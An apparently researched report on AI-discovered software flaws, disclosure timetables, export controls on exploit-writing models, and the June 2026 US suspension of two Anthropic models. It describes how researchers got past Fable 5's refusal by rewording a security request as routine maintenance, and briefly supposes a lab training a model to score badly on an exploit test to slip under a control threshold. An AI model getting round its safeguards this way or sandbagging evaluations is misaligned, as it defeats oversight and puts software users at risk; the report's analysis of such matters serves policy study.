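Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about when to publish full technical details once a fix is out. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days so that users have time to install the update. Project Zero used to do the same but has stopped. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so the wait creates "a false sense of secrecy". If that is right, Anthropic's delay mostly withholds information from defenders. Project Zero also ignores severity, because attackers are no more likely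 to find a serious flaw than a minor one.

Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline would put users at risk. They also worried that staff would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones with later deadlines, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Google is therefore phasing in the change.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can get a 14-day extension, while flaws that attackers are already exploiting have a shorter, seven-day deadline. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

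Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. VulnCheck complained in June 2026 that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic admitted that some high- and critical-severity reports were still overdue and gave the software maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have protected users, but it shows that a voluntary deadline does little to bind the company that sets it.

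OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to a timetable. The company normally publishes a flaw only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the maker has not acted. It may also report the flaw to government bodies such as CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, "in addition to, or instead of" the maker. Under its terms, the policy creates no contract and OpenAI may depart from it.

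### Can maintainers keep up?

Most open-source projects cannot keep up with the current rate of vulnerability reports. The number of vulnerabilities recorded per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 between versions 6.9 and 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. TechSpot notes that the great majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers, some of which the maintainers have deleted. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly on its 948 reports. But Linux has paid developers at many large companies, and most projects don't.

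Michał Górny, who packages software for the Linux distribution Gentoo, complains that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". In *The next circle of security hell* (2026), he explains that even a valid report takes work, because someone has to judge how serious the flaw is and whether the proposed fix breaks anything. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends its findings without human review.

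Checking findings before reporting them helps maintainers a good deal. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI pays the security firm Trail of Bits for similar checks. But Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck in its own reporting, so more checking also leaves more flaws waiting to be reported. Some maintainers would rather receive everything. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one.

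### Who can make a lab disclose, delay or hand over a flaw?

No general American law lets an agency order a lab to tell a software maker about a flaw. CISA can coordinate disclosure but depends on the finder's cooperation. If a lab gave a zero-day to the NSA, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would require the NSA to submit it for review, but it would put no duty on the lab.

European law applies to labs only as makers of products. If attackers exploited a flaw in OpenAI's desktop app, the company would have to report it within 24 hours. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product must also tell whoever maintains that component. A lab would then have to report a flaw in an open-source library that its app uses, but not one that its model found in unrelated software.

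Contracts are most likely to force a lab to delay disclosure, because a lab that tests a client's private code usually promises to keep the results confidential. Courts are less likely to order a delay. In 2008, Boston's transit authority obtained an order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, finding that the CFAA probably did not cover giving a talk.

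It is less clear whether the American government could make a lab hand over a flaw. Investigators can demand records with a subpoena or search warrant, but only for an investigation, and no court appears to have approved using either to collect exploits for an agency to use. The closest precedent is the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software that would help unlock the San Bernardino iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case once it found another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court ruled on how much help the government can demand.

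Chinese labs have less freedom. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, must report flaws in its own network products to the industry ministry within two days. If its models find a flaw in American software, it may tell the American maker but may not share unpublished details with other foreign companies that use the software. After the Log4j episode, it would probably also tell the ministry.

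## Do the intrusion-software controls cover an AI model that writes exploits?

The controls probably do not cover a general-purpose model. The Wassenaar entries of 2013 cover software specially designed to generate intrusion software, and frontier labs design their models for many kinds of work. An agent built only to write exploits fits the entries much better. The advice a general model gives about writing an exploit may need a licence even if the model does not.

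No government appears to have published a decision on any of these cases, so labs have to interpret the wording themselves. The lack of decisions became more pressing in June 2026, when the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models.

### A general-purpose model

Entry 4.D.4 covers software "specially designed or modified" for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software. GPT-6 Astra can generate intrusion software, so whether the entry covers it depends on whether OpenAI specially designed or modified it for that purpose.

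American regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. Software first qualifies if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. The regulations then exclude several kinds of qualifying software, including software that the maker developed as a general-purpose product. The exporter needs documents from the time of development to prove this.

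A frontier lab has a good case for that release, since most of its customers use the model for ordinary work. Some labs also say that their models' hacking ability surprised them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skills advanced faster than expected during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

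That argument gets weaker if a lab deliberately trains its model to write exploits, because the records the lab would need for the release might then show that exploit writing was a goal.

The words "or modified" could extend the controls to specialised versions of a model, such as the more permissive GPT-6.2 that OpenAI reserves for approved security users. Loosening a model's refusals does not teach it anything about exploits, so calling this a modification to generate them is a stretch. Further training on exploit tasks would fit the wording much better.

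Other countries may reach different answers because the Wassenaar lists do not define "specially designed", and SIPRI notes that some states interpret the term more strictly than others. SIPRI also thinks that controls could not cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

### An agent built only to write exploits

An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act. The program in an exploit-writing agent might give the model a target's code, run each attack the model writes on a test machine, return the error messages, and repeat until an attack works. If a company builds that program solely to write exploits, 4.D.4 seems to cover it, as it covers a penetration-testing program that generates disguised payloads.

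The agent's output still has to meet the definition of intrusion software. An exploit that takes over an up-to-date browser almost certainly meets it, because the exploit has to defeat the browser's protections and make the program run instructions supplied from outside. An agent that only produces crashes, to prove that a flaw exists, would probably fall outside the entry.

A seller could avoid much of the control by selling the agent's code separately from the model. The code that makes the agent write exploits may be a few thousand lines long, while nearly all the skill is in the general-purpose model it calls. The seller would need a licence, or an exception such as ACE, to send the code abroad, but the foreign customer could then connect it to any capable model. Posting the same code on a public website requires no licence, because American controls do not apply to most published software.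 The entry therefore affects a company that sells an agent to selected customers more than a hobbyist who publishes one.

### The weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. Sending weights abroad therefore gives away far more control than answering a foreign customer's questions.

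Model weights fit awkwardly into control lists that separate software from technology. Software means programs, and a file of weights does nothing until a program loads it. Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. SIPRI thinks this could conceivably include a fully trained model. If it does, the entry to consider is 4.E.1.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software.

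Controls on technology apply only to information that is "required", meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. An expert can identify that portion in a set of engineering drawings, but nobody can reliably do so in a general model's weights, where the ability to write exploits is mixed up with everything else the model can do. A lab could argue that no portion of the weights is required, while a strict official could argue that the whole file is, since the model can't write exploits without it.

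The lab's reading seems more likely to prevail, because the official's reading would also place the weights under every other technology entry for which the model contains enough information, from chipmaking to missile guidance. But 4.E.1.c could well cover the weights of a model trained mainly to write exploits.

The intrusion-software controls do not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, because published material is excluded. American rules leave out technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and the Wassenaar lists exempt material "in the public domain". Weights given only to approved customers would not qualify for either exemption.

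This exclusion now covers some very capable models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and posted its weights two weeks later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found it the strongest at cyber work of the open-weight models it evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. GLM-5.3 completed a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on the ExploitBench test, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. These tests ran in sealed environments, but they suggest that a control on American weights would have kept this level of skill scarce for less than five months.

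### An exploit that the model writes

Suppose a user in Singapore asks an American model how to exploit a flaw in a phone's operating system, and the model replies with working code and an explanation. If the code counts as intrusion software, only the explanation is controlled, under 4.E.1.c. The user could therefore receive the code without a licence, even though it is more immediately dangerous than the explanation. Officials who treat exploits as controlled would say that both need a licence.

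Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that American rules define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced it. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled under ITAR, the arms-export rules, in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check that the answers were right, and they did not disclose the categories, which may not have included hacking tools.

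The published-material exclusion gives a lab limited protection. A model that repeats a public write-up of an old flaw is passing on published information, but a zero-day exploit has no public write-up. Just Security adds that an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

The 2017 note on vulnerability disclosure helps in some cases. If the Singapore user worked for the phone's maker and wanted to fix the flaw, the exchange would probably count as disclosure or be close to it. The lab usually can't check who the user works for or what they intend to do.

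Just Security argues that the lab is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards the model has. Civil penalties for export violations don't require proof of fault, so a lab could be liable even if the user had tricked the model into answering. Treating the lab as the exporter is plausible, but in 2009 BIS told a cloud computing provider that it was not the exporter of data its customers produced on its machines. A lab could argue that its customers likewise produce the exploit and merely use its computers. The comparison seems weak, because a model supplies the know-how that the entry controls and rented computing power does not.

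Labs can't easily comply by checking each answer. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. ACE reduces the burden for exploit know-how, since most private users in most countries would qualify, but the lab would still have to recognise foreign government users and people in restricted countries.

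The same problem exists inside the labs, where staff use models before the safeguards are in place and answers that reach foreign colleagues could count as deemed exports. Universities and defence companies manage this with written plans for limiting and logging access, and Just Security suggests that labs do the same.

### Remote use

Frontier labs rarely send their models abroad. A customer uses the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another, while the model runs on servers the lab controls. The customer receives the model's answers but not a copy of the model.

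BIS has said for years that this kind of access is not an export of the software. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power over the internet is a service, which its regulations do not generally control. In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign staff who ran its systems. A 2014 opinion applied similar reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it.

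So even if BIS decided that GPT-6 Astra was specially designed to generate intrusion software, a company in Shanghai could use it over the internet without OpenAI needing a licence for the model. Any controlled know-how in the answers would be a separate export. OpenAI could still choose to refuse the customer.

The cloud opinions are replies to particular companies, and BIS can change its position. Another rule requires Americans to get a licence before they knowingly support certain foreign military-intelligence agencies, including China's, and it covers services as well as goods. A lab that knew its customer was one of these agencies could not rely on the cloud opinions to avoid that requirement.

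The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export-control statute to give BIS clearer power to require licences for foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, as it does for exports. The House passed one version in September 2024, which went no further, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have passed the second by early December 2026. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to write a rule, and that rule would not cover an unlisted model.

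Meanwhile, BIS has found a way to restrict remote access to chips. Its rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. A data centre that begins to serve such companies after receiving the chips also needs a licence. One reason BIS gives is that these companies could use the computing power to train models for cyber-espionage.

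Under the chip rule, BIS can attach conditions because the chips leave the United States. That method does not work for a lab's own model, which stays on the lab's servers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once wrote a control for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was mainly about chips, but it also created entry 4E091. This entry placed the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in the technology group. Exporters would have needed a licence for most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

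The entry avoided the arguments about "specially designed" and "required" by using a number, the amount of computing, which does not directly measure hacking ability. A large model would have needed a licence even if it had little skill at writing exploits, and a smaller model trained intensively on them would not have needed one.

BIS excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Because GLM-5.3 is only months behind the American frontier on cyber tests, such a control would cover a narrow range of models, though probably the ones that matter most to an intelligence service.

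Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a rule on chips that confirms the government never enforced the earlier one. The chip rule removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and its other changes, which should include the entry for weights.

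### The holding category

BIS could still control a model quickly by using a holding category, 0Y521. It created the category in 2012 for items that are not on the control list but give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments but not of other Wassenaar states, so Russia could not veto the control.

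An item in the category needs a licence for export to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The listing lasts one year, and BIS can normally renew it twice while it seeks a permanent entry.

BIS has already used the category for AI software. In January 2020 it listed software specially designed to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and it renewed the listing in 2021 and 2022. The description was narrow, and few companies sold anything that matched it.

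A description of exploit-writing models would be harder to draft. BIS could set a threshold score on a test such as ExploitBench, but a lab could train its model to do badly on it, and BIS would have to update the score every few months. BIS could instead set a threshold for model size or amount of computing, but that would have the drawbacks of the Diffusion Rule. A listing also would not control published weights or change how the rules treat remote use. It would be most useful against a lab that wanted to install its model on a foreign customer's servers.

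### China's Announcement No. 48

China has gone further than the Wassenaar states in naming AI hacking ability as a subject of export control. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it did not need other states' agreement.

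China's proposal would ban 14 of the technologies from export and require a licence for the other 26. Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue* (2026) lists technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI among those banned, and technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI's help among those needing a licence. The spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and would endanger everyone if non-state groups got hold of it.

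China's draft takes a simpler approach than Wassenaar. It names the AI technology by what it does, so it matters less whether somebody specially designed a general model to write exploits. But the draft raises a similar question about how much of a general model counts as malicious-code technology.

The ministry said most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) reports that the threshold for large models in general is two trillion parameters. Like the American rule, this threshold relies on size, which is a poor measure of hacking ability.

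The treatment of open and remote models is close to the American position. The spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. GLM-5.3 should therefore be exempt. Future open-source releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which require little more than filing a form. Serving foreign customers through an API, app or website would not count as exporting a restricted model, but installing it on their computers abroad would.

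These assurances about remote access concerned restricted models. It is less clear what would happen to a service that sold AI-written malware to foreigners, since that technology is on the prohibited list. It is also unclear whether a developer could release the weights of a model that is very good at writing malware, because the automatic licence seems to allow it but the prohibition seems to forbid it.

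The draft list does not yet ban anything, but companies have had to register some deals since the day the ministries published it. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, the Ministry of Commerce requires them to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreign party, even if the deal is already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The ministry will therefore have a record of these deals before it decides how strict to be.

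In 2020 the ministries added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. The current version dates from July 2025, when China added battery technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, presents those additions as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them. That explanation fits solar power better than AI hacking, where Chinese models are still somewhat behind.

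The public could comment until 15 November. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, so the registration duty is the only part in force.

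## What happened when the United States put export controls on Anthropic's models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, without first settling whether its control list covers AI models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

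### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

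The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic says that American officials, British testers at AISI and several private firms had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government had not objected.

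On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that President Trump signed off on the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

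The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. But the same source said that after learning export controls were coming, Anthropic's leaders argued with officials about how serious Amazon's finding was, so the company seems to have known roughly what the complaint was, even if nobody had shown it the evidence.

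In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. The requirement applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News, which saw the letter (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

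Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), no frontier lab could release anything.

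### The exemption and the lifting

Lutnick relaxed the requirement in two steps. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 came back first even though it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. This order made sense because officials could check each Mythos 5 user but could not check Fable 5's users.

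On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick based his decision on three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

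These are broad promises, and neither side has published detailed terms. Lutnick also wrote that the department could impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the controls, so it had a side in the matter, but the quoted text supports its reading.

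Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release;
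- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- help in writing a voluntary standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had accepted such a scale in June, much of the argument would have been about how far the jailbreak took users beyond existing tools.

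### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or support its work. Such users include intelligence units of the Chinese and Russian armed forces.

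Lutnick's letter described the risk in the terms of section 744.22. He does not appear to have explained how anyone would divert the models, or which military-intelligence work they would help. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the fear some factual basis. The firm still calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented, because section 744.22 names particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person everywhere.

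One argument for the requirement's wide reach is that a Chinese intelligence officer could evade Anthropic's existing block on users in adversary countries by posing as a customer in Singapore. But the same officer could pose as a customer in Ohio, and the requirement did not apply to American users. It would have stopped most of them from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

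Mayer Brown thinks the June letter was also the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered model weights, but the administration had refused to enforce it. Controlled technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording goes back to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

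BIS had sent "is informed" letters to technology companies before. It sent one to Nvidia in 2025 about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm. That letter concerned physical goods exported to a country of concern.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had long advised cloud companies that it is not one, and the House had passed a bill to change that.

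Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States. Letting them use something is a "deemed export" only if it amounts to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. A user who types a question and reads an answer learns nothing about the model's weights or design.

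The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the object code is not a deemed export.

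The comparison works only for people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the government has a simpler problem, which is that no part of the model leaves Anthropic's servers.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Model weights seemed to him the clearest case for control, but controlling them would mainly affect foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. He suggested that individual answers might also count as controlled technology. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. In the letter, Lutnick named the two models but did not mention individual answers, which makes the second theory harder to use in the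 letter's defence.

Other legal powers would also have had drawbacks. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, so it can control services that export law may not cover. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", and Anthropic could have argued that a chatbot's answers qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead describe the worrying abilities in its holding category for unlisted items, so that every lab would at least know which abilities were controlled.

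### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. She gives the fullest outside account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

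The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to examine the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers reworded the request as routine maintenance. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand over several steps.

Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, the finding, fixing and checking that security teams do every day. She did not dispute that the bypass was easy, but she argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's experience partly supports her argument, since its new classifier blocked the technique but also got in the way of more normal coding.

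Anthropic's account differs in one detail. The company says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output that Moussouris describes, because a script that checks a repair often tries to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot to gain from the result, but anyone with the report could repeat the tests, and Amazon worked with Anthropic on the review.

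David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a very different account. Rozenshtein quotes him saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. That phrase doesn't match Moussouris's description or Anthropic's tests. Officials may have had other information. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Nobody has explained where the suspicion came from.

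The Commerce Department's own testers reportedly reached a view that weakens its case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did that kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have reached that view only after the letter went out.

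### Was the order justified?

The decision to impose export controls looks most defensible given what officials knew that Friday. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so only those safeguards kept the public from that ability, and researchers had bypassed part of them within three days. Officials could not yet know whether the same method would unlock more. Waiting risked letting someone obtain an exploit, which could not be undone, while a model could return to service in a few weeks. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

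An official also answered the charge of singling out Anthropic by saying that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set. That explains why officials ignored GPT-5.5, but not why they reacted to a demonstration GPT-5.5 could match.

The critics' main point is that the order kept very little from an attacker. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and American export controls cannot reach them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 partly supported her prediction in August, when it came close to Mythos Preview on exploit tests and anyone could download it. But Mythos Preview dated from April, and nothing suggests that a Chinese lab had a model equal to Mythos 5 in June. A control that kept Mythos 5's full abilities from foreign spies might therefore have delayed them. This order could not, because it was prompted by a trick that also worked on Kimi K2.7.

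Much of the harm fell on defenders. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to end, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported over 120 signatories. Partners in Project Glasswing lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. AISI lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to rely less on American AI.

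Other critics suspected the June order was revenge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs attributed it more to confusion than malice. The Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a liability, the NSA had reportedly arranged to keep using Mythos because nothing else was as good, and the Commerce Department was trying to keep the technology from foreigners.

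The government's treatment of OpenAI slightly weakens the theory that it acted purely out of revenge. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. That request came before release, whereas the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution three days after Anthropic's release.

### No notice, no hearing

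Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls on the day and no formal chance to answer the evidence. Its customers had no warning. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through review by other departments and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal agreement (S&P Global, 2026).

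It is less clear that section 4817 allows such a short route. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the section's requirement for interagency review and public notice before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and whether other labs' models had faced the same test. They wanted answers by 26 June. No reply seems to be public, and Kessler's remarks in July answered only part of the letter.

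Companies have limited recourse in court against export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for judicial review. A company therefore has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. It is not enough to argue that a decision was arbitrary or that the department skipped public comment.

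Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the government over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other claims, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

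*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a ruling. Legion dropped the suit in July, after regaining access to the models, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide, and Legion could have replied that Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

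Anthropic was better placed to sue because the letter was addressed to it. But it was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in two courts and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Negotiation restored its models in under three weeks, far faster than a lawsuit was likely to. HSF Kramer concludes that other companies may also do better by cooperating. If they all cooperate, no judge will decide whether the Commerce Department can control access to a model this way.

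### Since the lifting

No second letter of this kind to a frontier lab appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the letters are private. The June letter became public only when Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies.

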